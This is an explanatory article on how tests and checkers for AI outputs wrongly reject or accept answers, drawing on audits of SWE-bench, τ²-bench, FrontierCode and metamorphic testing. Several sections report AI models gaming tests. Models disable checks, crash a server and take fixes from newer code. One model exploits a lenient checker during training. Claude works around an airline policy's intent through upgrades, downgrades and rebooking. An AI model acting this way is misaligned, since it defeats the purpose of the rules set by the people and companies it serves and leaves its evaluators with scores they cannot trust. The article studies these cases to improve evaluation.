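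Some of these patches may be wrong, because a looser test also lets more bad patches through. To see how many, the researchers made Claude loosen the tests on 79 tasks that neither model had flagged. This let through 29% of the patches that had failed on those tasks, and most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches the researchers read had fixed the reported case but missed a related one. When Claude could leave the tests on the 79 tasks unchanged, it always did.

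The gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that many of the rejected patches were correct. It is not conclusive, because Claude both helped flag the tests and rewrote them, and could have made the same mistake twice. Even so, the gap casts doubt on an assumption in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). That paper studied whether project maintainers would accept patches that pass the tests, and it counted every patch that failed as one they would refuse.

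### SWE-bench Pro before and after repair

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. Its issues come with extra written requirements, so its tests should check for fewer things that the task doesn't mention.

A LessWrong post from the next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. One task had tests that were wrong. They check an operator meaning "is not one of", and require the answer "false" when the value is 3 and the list contains 5, 3.14159 and 4. The right answer is "true" because 3 is not in the list, so the tests reject a correct patch and accept one that makes the same mistake.

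OpenAI then published its own audit in July, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with access to the code investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all 731). Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task, and this review found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

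That 30% includes more than false rejections, because "broken" also covers tests so weak that an incomplete patch can pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. The figure may also leave out some broken tasks, since neither the agents nor the engineers looked closely at tasks that the filter had missed. Aggarwal and Hu counted only overspecified tests and flagged 35% of the same 731 tasks, but they had no known good tasks from this benchmark to measure false alarms. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company Datacurve, which was launching a rival benchmark at the time, found wrong verdicts in roughly a third of the attempts it reviewed.

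*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough repair so far. AI agents searched for faults, 23 professional engineers spent 404 hours checking what they found, and the team repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Many of the repairs were small changes to the grading software, so this total is also a poor measure of false rejection by itself. A more informative figure is 141, the number of tasks whose main fault was that the tests required something the instructions never stated. In one of these, two agents followed an instruction to fall back on a folder's name and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample" because the original fix had removed the ending.

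Another 247 tasks had a fault in the grading software or its environment. For 16 of them, the list of required tests included a whole file, so a correct patch would fail if any unrelated test in that file failed.

After the repairs, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. OpenAI had reported that the best score on the old version was 80.3%. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the instructions are now clearer and the models and agent software may differ. But a model can hardly score 99.4% unless nearly all the tests accept its correct patches.

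### Answers that do not match the key

A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, but that answer can often be written in several ways. The checker, an ordinary program, picks out the final answer and compares it with a key. If the key is "1/2" and the checker compares characters, it will reject "0.5".

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic graders and reports that rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one of the studies, by Huang and colleagues, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that such checkers accepted were right, but the checkers rejected an average of 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, they rejected 42% to 65%. Cai and colleagues measured a false rejection rate of 10.4% on a well-known set of competition problems, with no false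 acceptances.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 38.5% of about 226,000 answers that a checker had rejected were correct. Most of these correct answers were rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistakes, not the share of correct answers that were rejected, and it depends on how many of the checked answers were correct.

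A checker's settings also strongly affect how many correct answers it rejects. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers rewrote answers in mathematically identical forms and gave them to four configurations of widely used checkers. The least tolerant configuration accepted 53.8% of the rewrites and the most tolerant accepted 95.2%. Two configurations of the same software disagreed on half of them. A team that reports a score without the checker's settings leaves out a factor that could change the score.

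Sometimes the answer key is wrong or incomplete. If it is wrong, even a checker that recognises every way of writing the key's answer will reject a correct one. Gupta and Joshi report that wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems. In another study they cite, Zhu and colleagues found that 16.4% of the apparently wrong model answers they collected were correct, because the key was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent answer.

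### Faults first blamed on the model

In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark that tests whether agents can get abandoned scientific software running again or build engineering programs from a written specification. Hidden programs grade the results. The team recorded 28 defects in these graders, of which 24 made them reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work. The researchers had first blamed the model in 27 of the 28 cases.

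Four of the defects were tolerances too tight for the specification's own method to meet. The researchers found them by solving every case as the specification instructed and measuring the remaining error. Running the reference program through the grader would not have exposed them, because that program had produced the expected answers and would always match them.

Other defects became apparent when several models gave the same "wrong" answer. In an accounting task, three models produced identical foreign-currency amounts that differed from the reference because the reference applied a scale factor that the specification never defined. In a factory-control task, three models produced identical logs in which an event came one step earlier than in the reference. The models were right, because the reference contradicted the specification's worked example.

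Agreement among models is a reason to investigate a reference answer, but it doesn't prove the reference wrong. In one case, four programs agreed on a value that differed from the reference, and the reference was correct. Richter and Papadakis found the same problem with a single model, whose repeated attempts often produced matching programs that all failed.

The ratio of 24 to two probably exaggerates how much more common false rejections are than false acceptances. People investigate when a strong model fails a task but rarely check when it passes, so false acceptances are more likely to go unnoticed.

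### Why a failed test means less as models improve

How far to trust a failed test depends on the model as well as the test. Let q be the share of a model's outputs that are correct. Let a be the false-rejection rate, the chance that the test fails a correct output, and b the false-acceptance rate, the chance that it passes a wrong one. Correct outputs that fail make up a share qa of all outputs, and wrong outputs that fail make up (1 − q)(1 − b). The share of failures that are false is therefore:

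qa / [qa + (1 − q)(1 − b)]

Suppose that a is 10%, close to what Cai and colleagues measured for mathematics, and b is 5%. The table applies the same test to 2,000 outputs from each of three models.

| Outputs that are correct (q) | Correct outputs that fail | Wrong outputs that fail | Failures that are false | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 950 | 10% | 47.5% |
| 90% | 180 | 190 | 49% | 81.5% |
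| 99% | 198 | 19 | 91% | 89.2% |

With these error rates, once q, the share of outputs that are correct, rises above about 90.5%, most failures are false, meaning that the test rejected a correct output. So when models take the same test, the developer should suspect the test if the strongest model fails, but the model if the weakest one does.

The last column shows how the test understates ability. A perfect model would score only 90%, because the test rejects one in ten correct outputs. Improving from 90% to 99% correct removes nine-tenths of the model's errors but raises its score by less than eight points.

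The formula assumes that every correct output has the same chance of rejection, but on real benchmarks false rejections cluster in certain tasks. Aggarwal and Hu found that the 30 leading entries solved an average of 88% of unflagged tasks but only 31% of flagged ones. This clustering makes failure on the tasks models fail most often especially weak evidence against a model. The two models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 entries had solved, compared with 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of the entries had solved. Some of the unsolved tasks are surely difficult as well, but a developer who studied them to learn what models can't do would mostly find bad tests.

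### What false rejections cost

A developer who believes a false rejection will try to repair something that works. In the recipe app, the developer might respond to the rejected omelette suggestion by telling the model to always suggest fried rice, which would make the test pass but the app worse. None of these audits measured how much time developers lose to such repairs, but the record kept by Liu and colleagues suggests that even people looking for faulty tests tend to blame the model first.

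Rejecting correct outputs makes benchmark comparisons misleading. If every patch that passed the loosened tests had counted, each of the 30 leading entries would have gained 33 to 60 of the 500 tasks, and 28 would have changed rank. These figures are upper limits, for the reason given above. They are still large enough to matter to a company such as OpenAI, which uses the scores in decisions about safety and release and may underestimate a model's dangers if the scores understate its abilities.

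Narrow tests can also reward a model for having seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. An agent that worked only from the issue could have written a good patch and still failed the tests.

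Developers often train coding models by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a task, tests score them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If the tests reject a correct attempt, training makes the model less likely to produce it again.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of about 2,400 tasks for training these agents. Claude and GPT models judged each condition in the tests. When either suspected that a condition was unfair, coding agents wrote alternative fixes that followed the issue and ran the tests on them. In 55% of the 2,001 tasks that the models judged, the tests rejected an alternative that a model considered reasonable. Two of the researchers checked 45 suspect conditions without knowing the verdicts and agreed that the issue or the code left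 33 of them open.

One of these tasks is to warn users of pandas, a data-analysis library, that a certain way of supplying data will soon stop working. The issue doesn't give the wording, but the test requires the exact sentence that the project's programmers wrote. All eight attempts in one group added a warning, but four failed only because of their wording. Only the two that reproduced the programmers' sentence earned a reward, so training on this group taught the model to match a sentence it had never seen in the task.

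Many developers drop tasks that a model never solves, assuming they are too hard. In a sample of 512 tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that 74% of the never-solved tasks had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those the model sometimes solved. But dropping the never-solved tasks helped little. When all eight attempts at a task fail, they get the same score, so the model learns almost nothing from them, whether or not the attempts were correct. The harm comes from tasks that the model sometimes passes even though their tests reject correct fixes, and a filter based on success rates keeps those tasks.

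To measure the harm, the researchers trained a small model three times on the original sample and three times on 512 audited tasks of matching difficulty. The models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. Results from individual runs overlapped, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. But Xu and colleagues saw a similar gain in mathematics, where the average score rose from 51.8 to 54.5 when a small model rechecked the answers the rules had rejected.

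### Tests that pass faulty behaviour

Tests also often accept wrong outputs, so false rejections alone don't justify making tests more lenient. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 different patches that had passed the tests on the tasks they audited. At least 26% were wrong, and the researchers had a short program that exposed the mistake in each of these.

Liu and colleagues recorded two false acceptances, one of them in a task to write a fluid-flow simulator. A 134-line program evaluated formulas printed in the specification without simulating anything, and reported one of its own error measurements as zero. After the researchers renamed one of its outputs, it passed every check, because the grader read the reported error instead of calculating it. The team withdrew its earlier claim that success on this task showed real skill at simulation.

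Programmers write regression tests to record a program's current behavior, so that they notice if a later change alters it. If the program is already wrong, a test may record the mistake as the expected output and then reject the corrected program. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted small faults in 145 past changes to three large Python projects, choosing faults that the projects' own tests missed. They then had a language model write regression tests for the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, while only 2.4% to 4.8% caught the fault.

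After several more changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of these tests still enforced the fault. Each one falsely accepts the faulty program until somebody repairs it, then falsely rejects the repaired version. The faults were artificial and nobody reviewed the tests, so a careful team should do better.

In training, false acceptances can do far more damage than false rejections. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage depends on whether the model can learn to trigger the error. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its true success rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when trained with an accurate checker. False rejections mostly slowed learning or lowered the final score somewhat. A team that loosens a strict test for use in training may therefore end up with a worse model.

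### Trying a checker on known cases

The best way to catch a checker's errors is to run it on outputs whose correct verdicts are already known. Most teams confirm that the reference solution passes, but this shows only that the test accepts the expected output. Finding false rejections requires valid solutions that differ from the reference, and finding false acceptances requires deliberately flawed ones. One omelette recipe and one chicken fried rice recipe would have exposed both errors in the recipe check.

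In *EngiWorld*, Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested the checkers for a benchmark of 1,301 tasks in professional engineering software. The task writers decided in advance which submissions should pass, and a second person reviewed their decisions without relying on the checkers' verdicts. After some repairs, the checkers accepted all 96 reference solutions in a random sample and all 85 alternative solutions, and rejected all 42 defective ones.

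A perfect result on samples of this size does not rule out errors. Even if the cases were random and independent, 85 correct acceptances would be consistent with a false-rejection rate of up to about 3.5%, and 42 correct rejections with a false-acceptance rate of up to about 7%, at 95% confidence. The cases were also narrow. Eighty of the alternatives tested whether a task accepted work from either of two simulation programs, and the other five were alternative designs for lightweight parts. The defective submissions were either empty or contained a report of results without the engineering files. A checker that rejects these may still accept a submission with a subtler defect, such as a bridge with one beam missing.

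*Veritas* (2026) shows why it is worth testing checkers on subtly flawed outputs. Its audit of several benchmarks included 146 tasks from τ²-bench, which tests agents on customer service. In 33 of them, the checker correctly rejected an agent that did nothing, but it accepted one that came close and got something wrong. The audit also tested MCP-Atlas, whose grader is a language model, with reworded correct answers. The grader rejected a correct rewording in 47 of 500 tasks. In 72 tasks, its verdict changed when it received the same input again, so testing this kind of grader once on each known case is not enough.

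A team can test a checker only on the alternatives it thinks of, and the person who wrote the test has trouble thinking of them. To address this, whenever an engineer rewrote a task's instructions, Dan and colleagues had a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, solve it from the new text alone. They kept the rewritten instructions only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

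## Can an output fail its test and still be useful?

An output can fail its test and still be useful, most simply when the test is wrong. Some correct patches failed SWE-bench's tests but would have been as useful as the ones that passed. Cases are harder to judge when an output departs from what the test's author intended but still helps somebody, because people can reasonably disagree about whether it should have passed.

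### A ticket the airline would not change

In the airline tasks of τ²-bench, an agent serves customers of a fictional airline under a written company policy. A language model plays each customer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes one task in which a distressed customer wants to fly two days later but holds a basic economy ticket. The policy does not allow changes to basic economy flights, so the benchmark's expected response is a refusal.

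Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, worked through the options in its written reasoning:

1. It could not change the flights, because the ticket was basic economy.
2. It could change the cabin, because the policy says that "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights".
3. After an upgrade to economy or business, the ticket would no longer be basic economy, and the policy allows flight changes on other tickets.

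Claude therefore upgraded the cabin first and changed the flights afterwards, at extra cost to the customer. The benchmark scored this as a failure.

Anthropic describes two variations in the model's system card, a document reporting tests of a new model. In some conversations, Claude moved the customer back to the cheaper cabin once the flights had changed. In others, it cancelled the ticket and booked a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification".

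These solutions lowered Claude's score. On the original airline tasks, Opus 4.5 and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 70%. On Anthropic's corrected version, Opus 4.5 scored 87.8% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4%, a gap of about ten points that didn't appear on the original tasks. The corrections also fixed unrelated faults, and Anthropic doesn't report how much the loopholes alone had lowered the scores.

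### The customer, the airline and the benchmark's author

The customer got the later flight. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, calls this "a better solution for the user" than the expected one. That seems right if the upgrade cost less than a new ticket, though the customer was simulated, so we can't tell how a real one would feel about the price.

How the airline would judge the upgrade is harder to guess. When Anthropic released the model, it called the upgrade "insightful (and legitimate)" in the announcement, but in the system card it described the same behaviour as a loophole leading to an outcome that "the policy was designed to prevent".

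There is a good case for calling it legitimate. The policy permits each step, and an airline that sells cheap, inflexible tickets presumably wants customers who need flexibility to pay for it, as this customer did. The case is much weaker if the customer then returns to basic economy. If the airline refunds the difference, the customer has changed a basic economy flight for free, and the rule has no effect.

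Whether an agent may cancel and rebook also depends on the case. The policy lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking, even in basic economy, so an agent that replaces a ticket bought that morning is doing something the airline clearly allows.

Sierra, the company that made τ²-bench, expected a refusal. The airline is invented, so Sierra is as entitled as anyone to say what the airline wants. But according to Anthropic, the benchmark scored the upgrade as a failure because nobody had anticipated it. So the expected refusal shows what Sierra thought the policy implied, but it doesn't show that Sierra had considered the upgrade and ruled it out.

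Answer keys for these tasks have also been unreliable. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on a Princeton University site that compares agents, reports known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the benchmark's first version. According to the companion page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, some of the answer keys contradicted the policy. Sierra has since adopted corrections to its customer-service tasks from outside contributors, including several from Anthropic.

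The remaining possibility is that the policy was at fault. When Anthropic reworded it to say that the aim was to prevent any route to a modification, Claude stopped using the loopholes, so the original wording was at least part of the cause. But this doesn't show that an airline would choose the new wording. It could just as well advertise the upgrade as a way to change a flight.

The paid upgrade is best treated as undecided because the policy's wording supports it, the policy's purpose is unclear, and nobody with authority over the policy had considered the case. Anthropic's guide says a good task is one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and this task probably doesn't meet that standard. Anthropic no longer recommends the airline tasks for comparing models or measuring how well they follow a policy.

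### A bug that did what the user wanted

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed a researcher working on a voice assistant for cars, whose team asks people to think aloud while they use the product. Sometimes the assistant does something only roughly related to what the person did. The engineers see a bug, but the user says, "that was so cool. It just did what I wanted."

The user's reaction counts for more here than the airline customer's does, because the result doesn't depend on company policy. If the assistant is meant to do what drivers want, the engineers' tests may have defined the right response too narrowly.

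This account is only one person's recollection of how such sessions go, and it gives no details of what the assistant did. A response that pleases one driver by luck may annoy the next, and a driver may not notice a side effect that an engineer would. The team would need to check whether the assistant does the same thing again and whether other users want it. The engineers can at least learn why the user was pleased, because the user thinks aloud.

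### Patches that pass but nobody wants

An output can also pass its test and be of little use. For a patch, one sign of usefulness is whether the project's maintainers would merge it into the main version of the code. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, by the research organisation METR, reports a review of 296 AI-written patches by four maintainers from three projects. The patches came from five models and covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR didn't tell the maintainers which patches were AI-written.

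The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted 68% of them, although the projects had merged all 47. METR used this rate as the baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted had an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have refused roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark scores.

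Some of these patches were refused because they didn't fix the problem or broke something else, so the tests that passed them made ordinary false acceptances. Others were refused for poor quality, such as being too wordy or ignoring the project's conventions. Only this second group contains working patches that the project doesn't want.

A refused patch might still save a maintainer time, so METR also asked how far each one had got towards a version the maintainer would merge. Counting every patch that got more than 80% of the way as a success gave very similar results, so many of the refused patches were not close to being mergeable.

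The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the rates may be out of date. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks, but they also ignored missing tests, which favoured the AI patches.

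### Grading on the maintainer's question

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built around whether a maintainer would merge a patch. It comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers wrote the grading criteria for tasks from their own projects and marked some as blockers, which a patch must meet to be merged. The other criteria cover qualities such as readability, which affect the score but wouldn't stop a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise it passes, and its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

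One task is to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the program's error output. A user would see the same message either way. But if somebody later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of these warnings will go there. The maintainers made this a blocker, so the patch fails.

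A person who only runs the program would probably call this patch correct, but someone who has to maintain the program for years has good reason to refuse the patch, because they are judging its usefulness over a longer period.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version of the benchmark, released in October, with 43% more blockers. The best model at its launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. A patch that clears every blocker can still lose marks for quality, so the score is not the share of patches that maintainers would merge. The share that pass must be at least 45.5% and is probably higher.

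Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. If the prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent should fix both. OpenAI objected to similar unstated requirements in SWE-bench. The difference is whether a competent contributor could infer the requirement. A contributor can find the second bug by reading the surrounding code, but can't infer that a function must be called `get_annotation`. Cases between these two require judgment, so a benchmark that grades unstated requirements will sometimes fail a patch that another maintainer would accept.

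Merged code isn't always correct. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. When Cognition reviewed the merged changes, it often found that they mishandled unusual cases, and one contained a security vulnerability.

### What separates a surprise from gaming the test

Some unexpected solutions pass a test by defeating its purpose. For *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched past test records at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They found two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model finds the answer, for example by looking up a newer version of the code with the bug fixed. In grader gaming, it exploits a weakness in the scoring, for example by disabling the checks that its patch would fail.

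Successful cheating was rare on SWE-bench Verified, where contamination appeared in 0.1% of the records and grader gaming in 0.2%. The rate was 4.8% on an internal set of security tasks, where the model sometimes crashed the server instead of exploiting the particular vulnerability it was supposed to. These figures are lower bounds, since the search may have missed cases.

Looking at whether a model broke a written rule is a poor way to identify gaming. Disabling the checks is not a repair, even if the task's author never thought to forbid it. A model can also break a formatting rule without gaining an unfair advantage.

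It is better to judge an output by the purpose of the task. This rules out disabling the checks, which leaves the bug in place, but it wrongly allows a fix taken from a newer version of the program. That fix is correct, and a developer with a broken program would be glad to have it. It is a problem only in a test, where the score is supposed to show that the model can repair the bug itself.

Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what an evaluation is meant to measure and how the test works, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* adds that the definition doesn't depend on whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have understood what the evaluator wanted. The reason is that a score won through a loophole may not predict how the model will do elsewhere, and it puts models that respected the test's intent at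 a disadvantage.

This definition seems right for deciding whether a score counts, but it doesn't determine whether an output is acceptable. Claude's upgrade is hard to call cheating under it, because the upgrade lost points and so gave no false impression of skill. Whether the failing mark was fair depends on what the airline tasks are meant to measure. Sierra says it aims to test whether agents follow policies "in a consistent manner", which doesn't specify whether a policy's wording or its purpose takes priority.

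An airline would worry instead that a model might violate the spirit of its instructions. NIST treats this as a separate problem that matters in real use. A company that can't rely on an agent to follow the purpose of a rule has to write rules without gaps. Anthropic advises its business customers to do roughly that, especially when they want to prevent an outcome and not just one way of reaching it.

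Judging an output by intent also assumes that someone had a relevant intent. The evaluator who wrote a bug-fixing task surely meant the model to fix the bug, but Sierra may have had no view about upgrades. When the intent is missing or unclear, a team can describe the method as well as the result to the person who set the requirement. Someone who asked for a repair would reject the result on learning that the agent had disabled the checks. An airline manager told about the upgrade might approve it or close the loophole, and either decision would settle how to judge similar outputs later.

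### Recording two verdicts

A team can avoid much of this confusion by recording separately whether an output met the requirement and whether it was useful. The first entry should name the requirement, and the second should say who found the output useful and how the team knows. Both need an "undecided" option. Applied to some of these cases, the record might look like this:

| Output | Met the requirement? | Useful? | Next step |
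|---|---|---|---|
| Flight changed after a paid upgrade | Undecided | Yes, to the customer | Ask whoever owns the policy, then reword it |
| Car assistant's unplanned response | No, according to the engineers | Yes, to one user | Test it with more users |
| Warning printed in two different ways | No, it fails a blocker | Yes for now, but a risk to maintainers | Revise the patch |
| Fix taken from a newer version | Yes | Yes | Keep the fix, but discard the score |
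| Checks disabled to pass | No | No | Reject the patch and protect the checks |

The fix from a newer version shows why a team running a benchmark needs a third entry, for whether the result counts as evidence of the model's ability. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system that can record this, in which language models read the full record of each attempt, including its original score, and can add an "unintended solution" flag when cheating led directly to success. The system keeps the original score, so a person can later check whether the flag was justified.

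Combining the verdicts into one number hides which test the output failed. Anthropic's guide suggests using several graders for a customer-service task, such as one that checks whether the agent processed the refund and another that checks whether it showed empathy, and it allows developers to add up the weighted scores. Suppose that following the policy and satisfying the customer each count for half. An agent that breaks the policy to please the customer scores 50%, and so does one that follows the policy but leaves the customer dissatisfied. The first agent needs firmer limits, while the second needs to look harder for permitted ways to help.

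A team that treats correctness as proof of usefulness may expect too much of a model. For example, it might read a SWE-bench score as the share of patches a project would merge. Training an airline agent on the refusals that a test expects could also teach it to stop offering upgrades the airline would have been happy to sell.

Treating usefulness as proof of correctness can do more harm, because the person who likes an output may be unable to see what is wrong with it, or the mistake may harm someone else. For example, a customer will probably welcome a refund that company policy forbids. People also approve of flawed answers that please them, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering.

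## How much can be checked without a single expected answer?

Developers can find many faults without an expected output. They can check one property of a reply, compare the reply with an earlier one, or ask related questions and look for contradictions. These methods are much better at exposing faults than at ruling them out, and several also raise false alarms.

### Partial checks

A partial check tests one property that every acceptable output must have. Dobslaw and colleagues list several for their system that labels problem reports. The reply must contain exactly one label from a list of four, and nothing else. If a separate program has matched the report to an earlier one, the reply must also give the earlier report's number. Ordinary code can check all this without being given the correct label.

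An output is wrong if it lacks a property that every correct answer must have. For example, if a model must give each problem report exactly one label, the reply "BUG or FEATURE" is wrong whatever the report was about. An output that passes such checks can still be wrong, because "BUG" satisfies every format rule even if the user was requesting a new feature.

Checks for completeness and forbidden content are less dependable because they often just look for particular words, as the recipe app's "fried rice" check did. A ban on the word "chicken" would reject a vegetarian recipe that says to use vegetable stock instead of chicken stock. A check for the words "eggs", "rice" and "spinach" would accept "Sorry, I have no ideas for eggs, rice and spinach". Anthropic's guide describes code-based graders as fast, cheap and easy to debug, but brittle when a valid output doesn't match the expected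 pattern.

A single short test can produce both kinds of error. Dobslaw and colleagues give sample code for testing DroidAgent, an agent that operates Android apps, on the task of creating a flashcard deck named "Computer Science". The test passes if those words are on the final screen and the agent took fewer than 20 actions. But the words appear as soon as the agent types the name, so an agent that stopped before pressing "OK" would probably pass without creating the deck. In one of the researchers' runs, the agent created the deck but took exactly 20 actions, so this test would fail it. That would be a false rejection if the limit was a guess, but not if it was a real requirement.

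Since partial checks need no expected output, a product can also run them on live replies and ask the model again after a failure. If 1% of replies are malformed and the attempts are independent, one retry cuts the rate to 0.01%. The improvement is smaller if some requests produce malformed replies nearly every time.

### Comparison with an earlier version

A team that trusts the current version of its product can save that version's outputs and compare them with the next version's, but a mismatch proves only that something changed, not that the new output is wrong.

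Two DroidAgent runs produced different logs, even though both used GPT-4o and successfully created the deck. One log has seven steps and the other has eight, because in the longer run the agent tapped the text box and typed the name in separate steps. Several of the matching taps also landed a few pixels apart. A line-by-line comparison would show differences throughout, although nothing had gone wrong and nobody had changed the software.

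A match between the two versions' outputs is weak evidence too, because the new version may have kept an old mistake. The regression tests that Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis studied often preserved faults this way.

Comparing success rates is more informative than comparing texts. Anthropic advises teams to keep a set of tasks that the agent already handles, with a pass rate close to 100%, so that a drop signals a problem. The size of the drop and the number of runs both matter. When Dobslaw and colleagues ran DroidAgent ten times with each of two models, it succeeded once with GPT-3.5 and nine times with GPT-4o. If both models succeeded half the time, a gap at least that wide would appear in only about one in 2,500 such comparisons. A fall from nine successes to seven would be much harder to interpret, because two versions that both succeed 80% of the time will differ by at least two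 successes in about 40% of ten-run comparisons.

### Comparison by meaning

Because exact comparison flags harmless rewording, many tools compare meanings. One method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model calculates from texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. The program scores how close two lists are and treats the texts as equivalent if the score passes a threshold. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* describes tests with a threshold of 0.8, which the researchers chose after looking at sample pairs.

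This score missed some obvious matches. In the study's question-answering tests, 31% of the false alarms arose because the score didn't match two ways of saying that the answer was unknown. In another task, which asked how two people or things were related, 24% of the false alarms came from answers that differed but were both right. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I. The score may also rate opposite instructions as similar, such as "Take this medicine with food" and "Take this medicine without food", which share a subject and nearly all their words.

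Entailment is a stricter test. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. "I own a car" entails "I own a vehicle", but not the reverse, since the vehicle could be a quad bike. Two texts have the same meaning only if each entails the other, so a good entailment checker would recognize that the two medicine instructions differ in meaning.

The checker is usually another language model, which also makes mistakes. In the same study, answers from GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 to unaltered entailment questions differed from the human labels in about 29% of the tests. Those models are now old, and some of the labels may be debatable. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) reports better results from an entailment model used to filter rewritten test inputs. People approved 94.7% of the rewrites it accepted, but it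 also rejected some good ones.

Even a perfect test of equivalence would be too strict for many tasks. Two good summaries of an article may select different facts, so neither entails the other. For summaries, it makes more sense to check only whether the article entails each sentence of the summary. A failure suggests an invented or distorted fact, but this check can't detect whether the summary omitted the main point.

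### Metamorphic relations

Metamorphic testing avoids the need for a correct output by running a program on related inputs. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, traces it to a 1998 report by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu. Instead of asking what the output should be, the tester asks how it should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. If f is the program, a metamorphic relation between two inputs has the form:

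Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here Rᵢ is the relation between the inputs and Rₒ is the relation that must then hold between the outputs.

Suppose a program calculates sines to 100 digits and nobody has the correct digits for sin 1.234. Since sin(π − x) = sin x, the program should give the same result for 1.234 and π − 1.234. If the results differ by more than rounding can explain, at least one is wrong, though the test doesn't show which. If they agree, both may still be wrong, because a program that returned twice the correct sine, or zero for every input, would also pass.

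*Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language by changing "I'm so tired" to "I'm so exhausted" and checking that the model assigns both the same sentiment. Nobody has to label either sentence, and a tester can apply the same relation to any sentence containing a word with a suitable synonym.

### When the relation itself is wrong

The sine relation is a theorem, but relations about language are closer to rules of thumb, and the same relation can be valid for one task and invalid for another. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review should leave a label of "positive" unchanged, but it could reasonably raise a numerical score.

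One of Racharak and colleagues' examples looks invalid. Under their negation relation, adding a negative to the question should reverse the model's answer. They illustrate this by changing "would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" to "would it be not uncommon to find a penguin in Miami?" But "not uncommon" means fairly common, so the right answer to both questions is no, and a model that answered both correctly would fail the test.

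Relations for ordinary software can have the same weakness. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026), a plausible relation for software that reads YAML, a format for settings files, raised a false alarm because it didn't hold for YAML's notation for blocks of text. The researchers gave ChatGPT the cause and an example and asked it to repair the test, but the repair mostly handled cases like the example. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) argues that optimisation, the search for the best plan within given limits, is one of the few fields with an endless supply of provable relations. For instance, adding a restriction to a delivery problem can never lower the cost of the cheapest plan.

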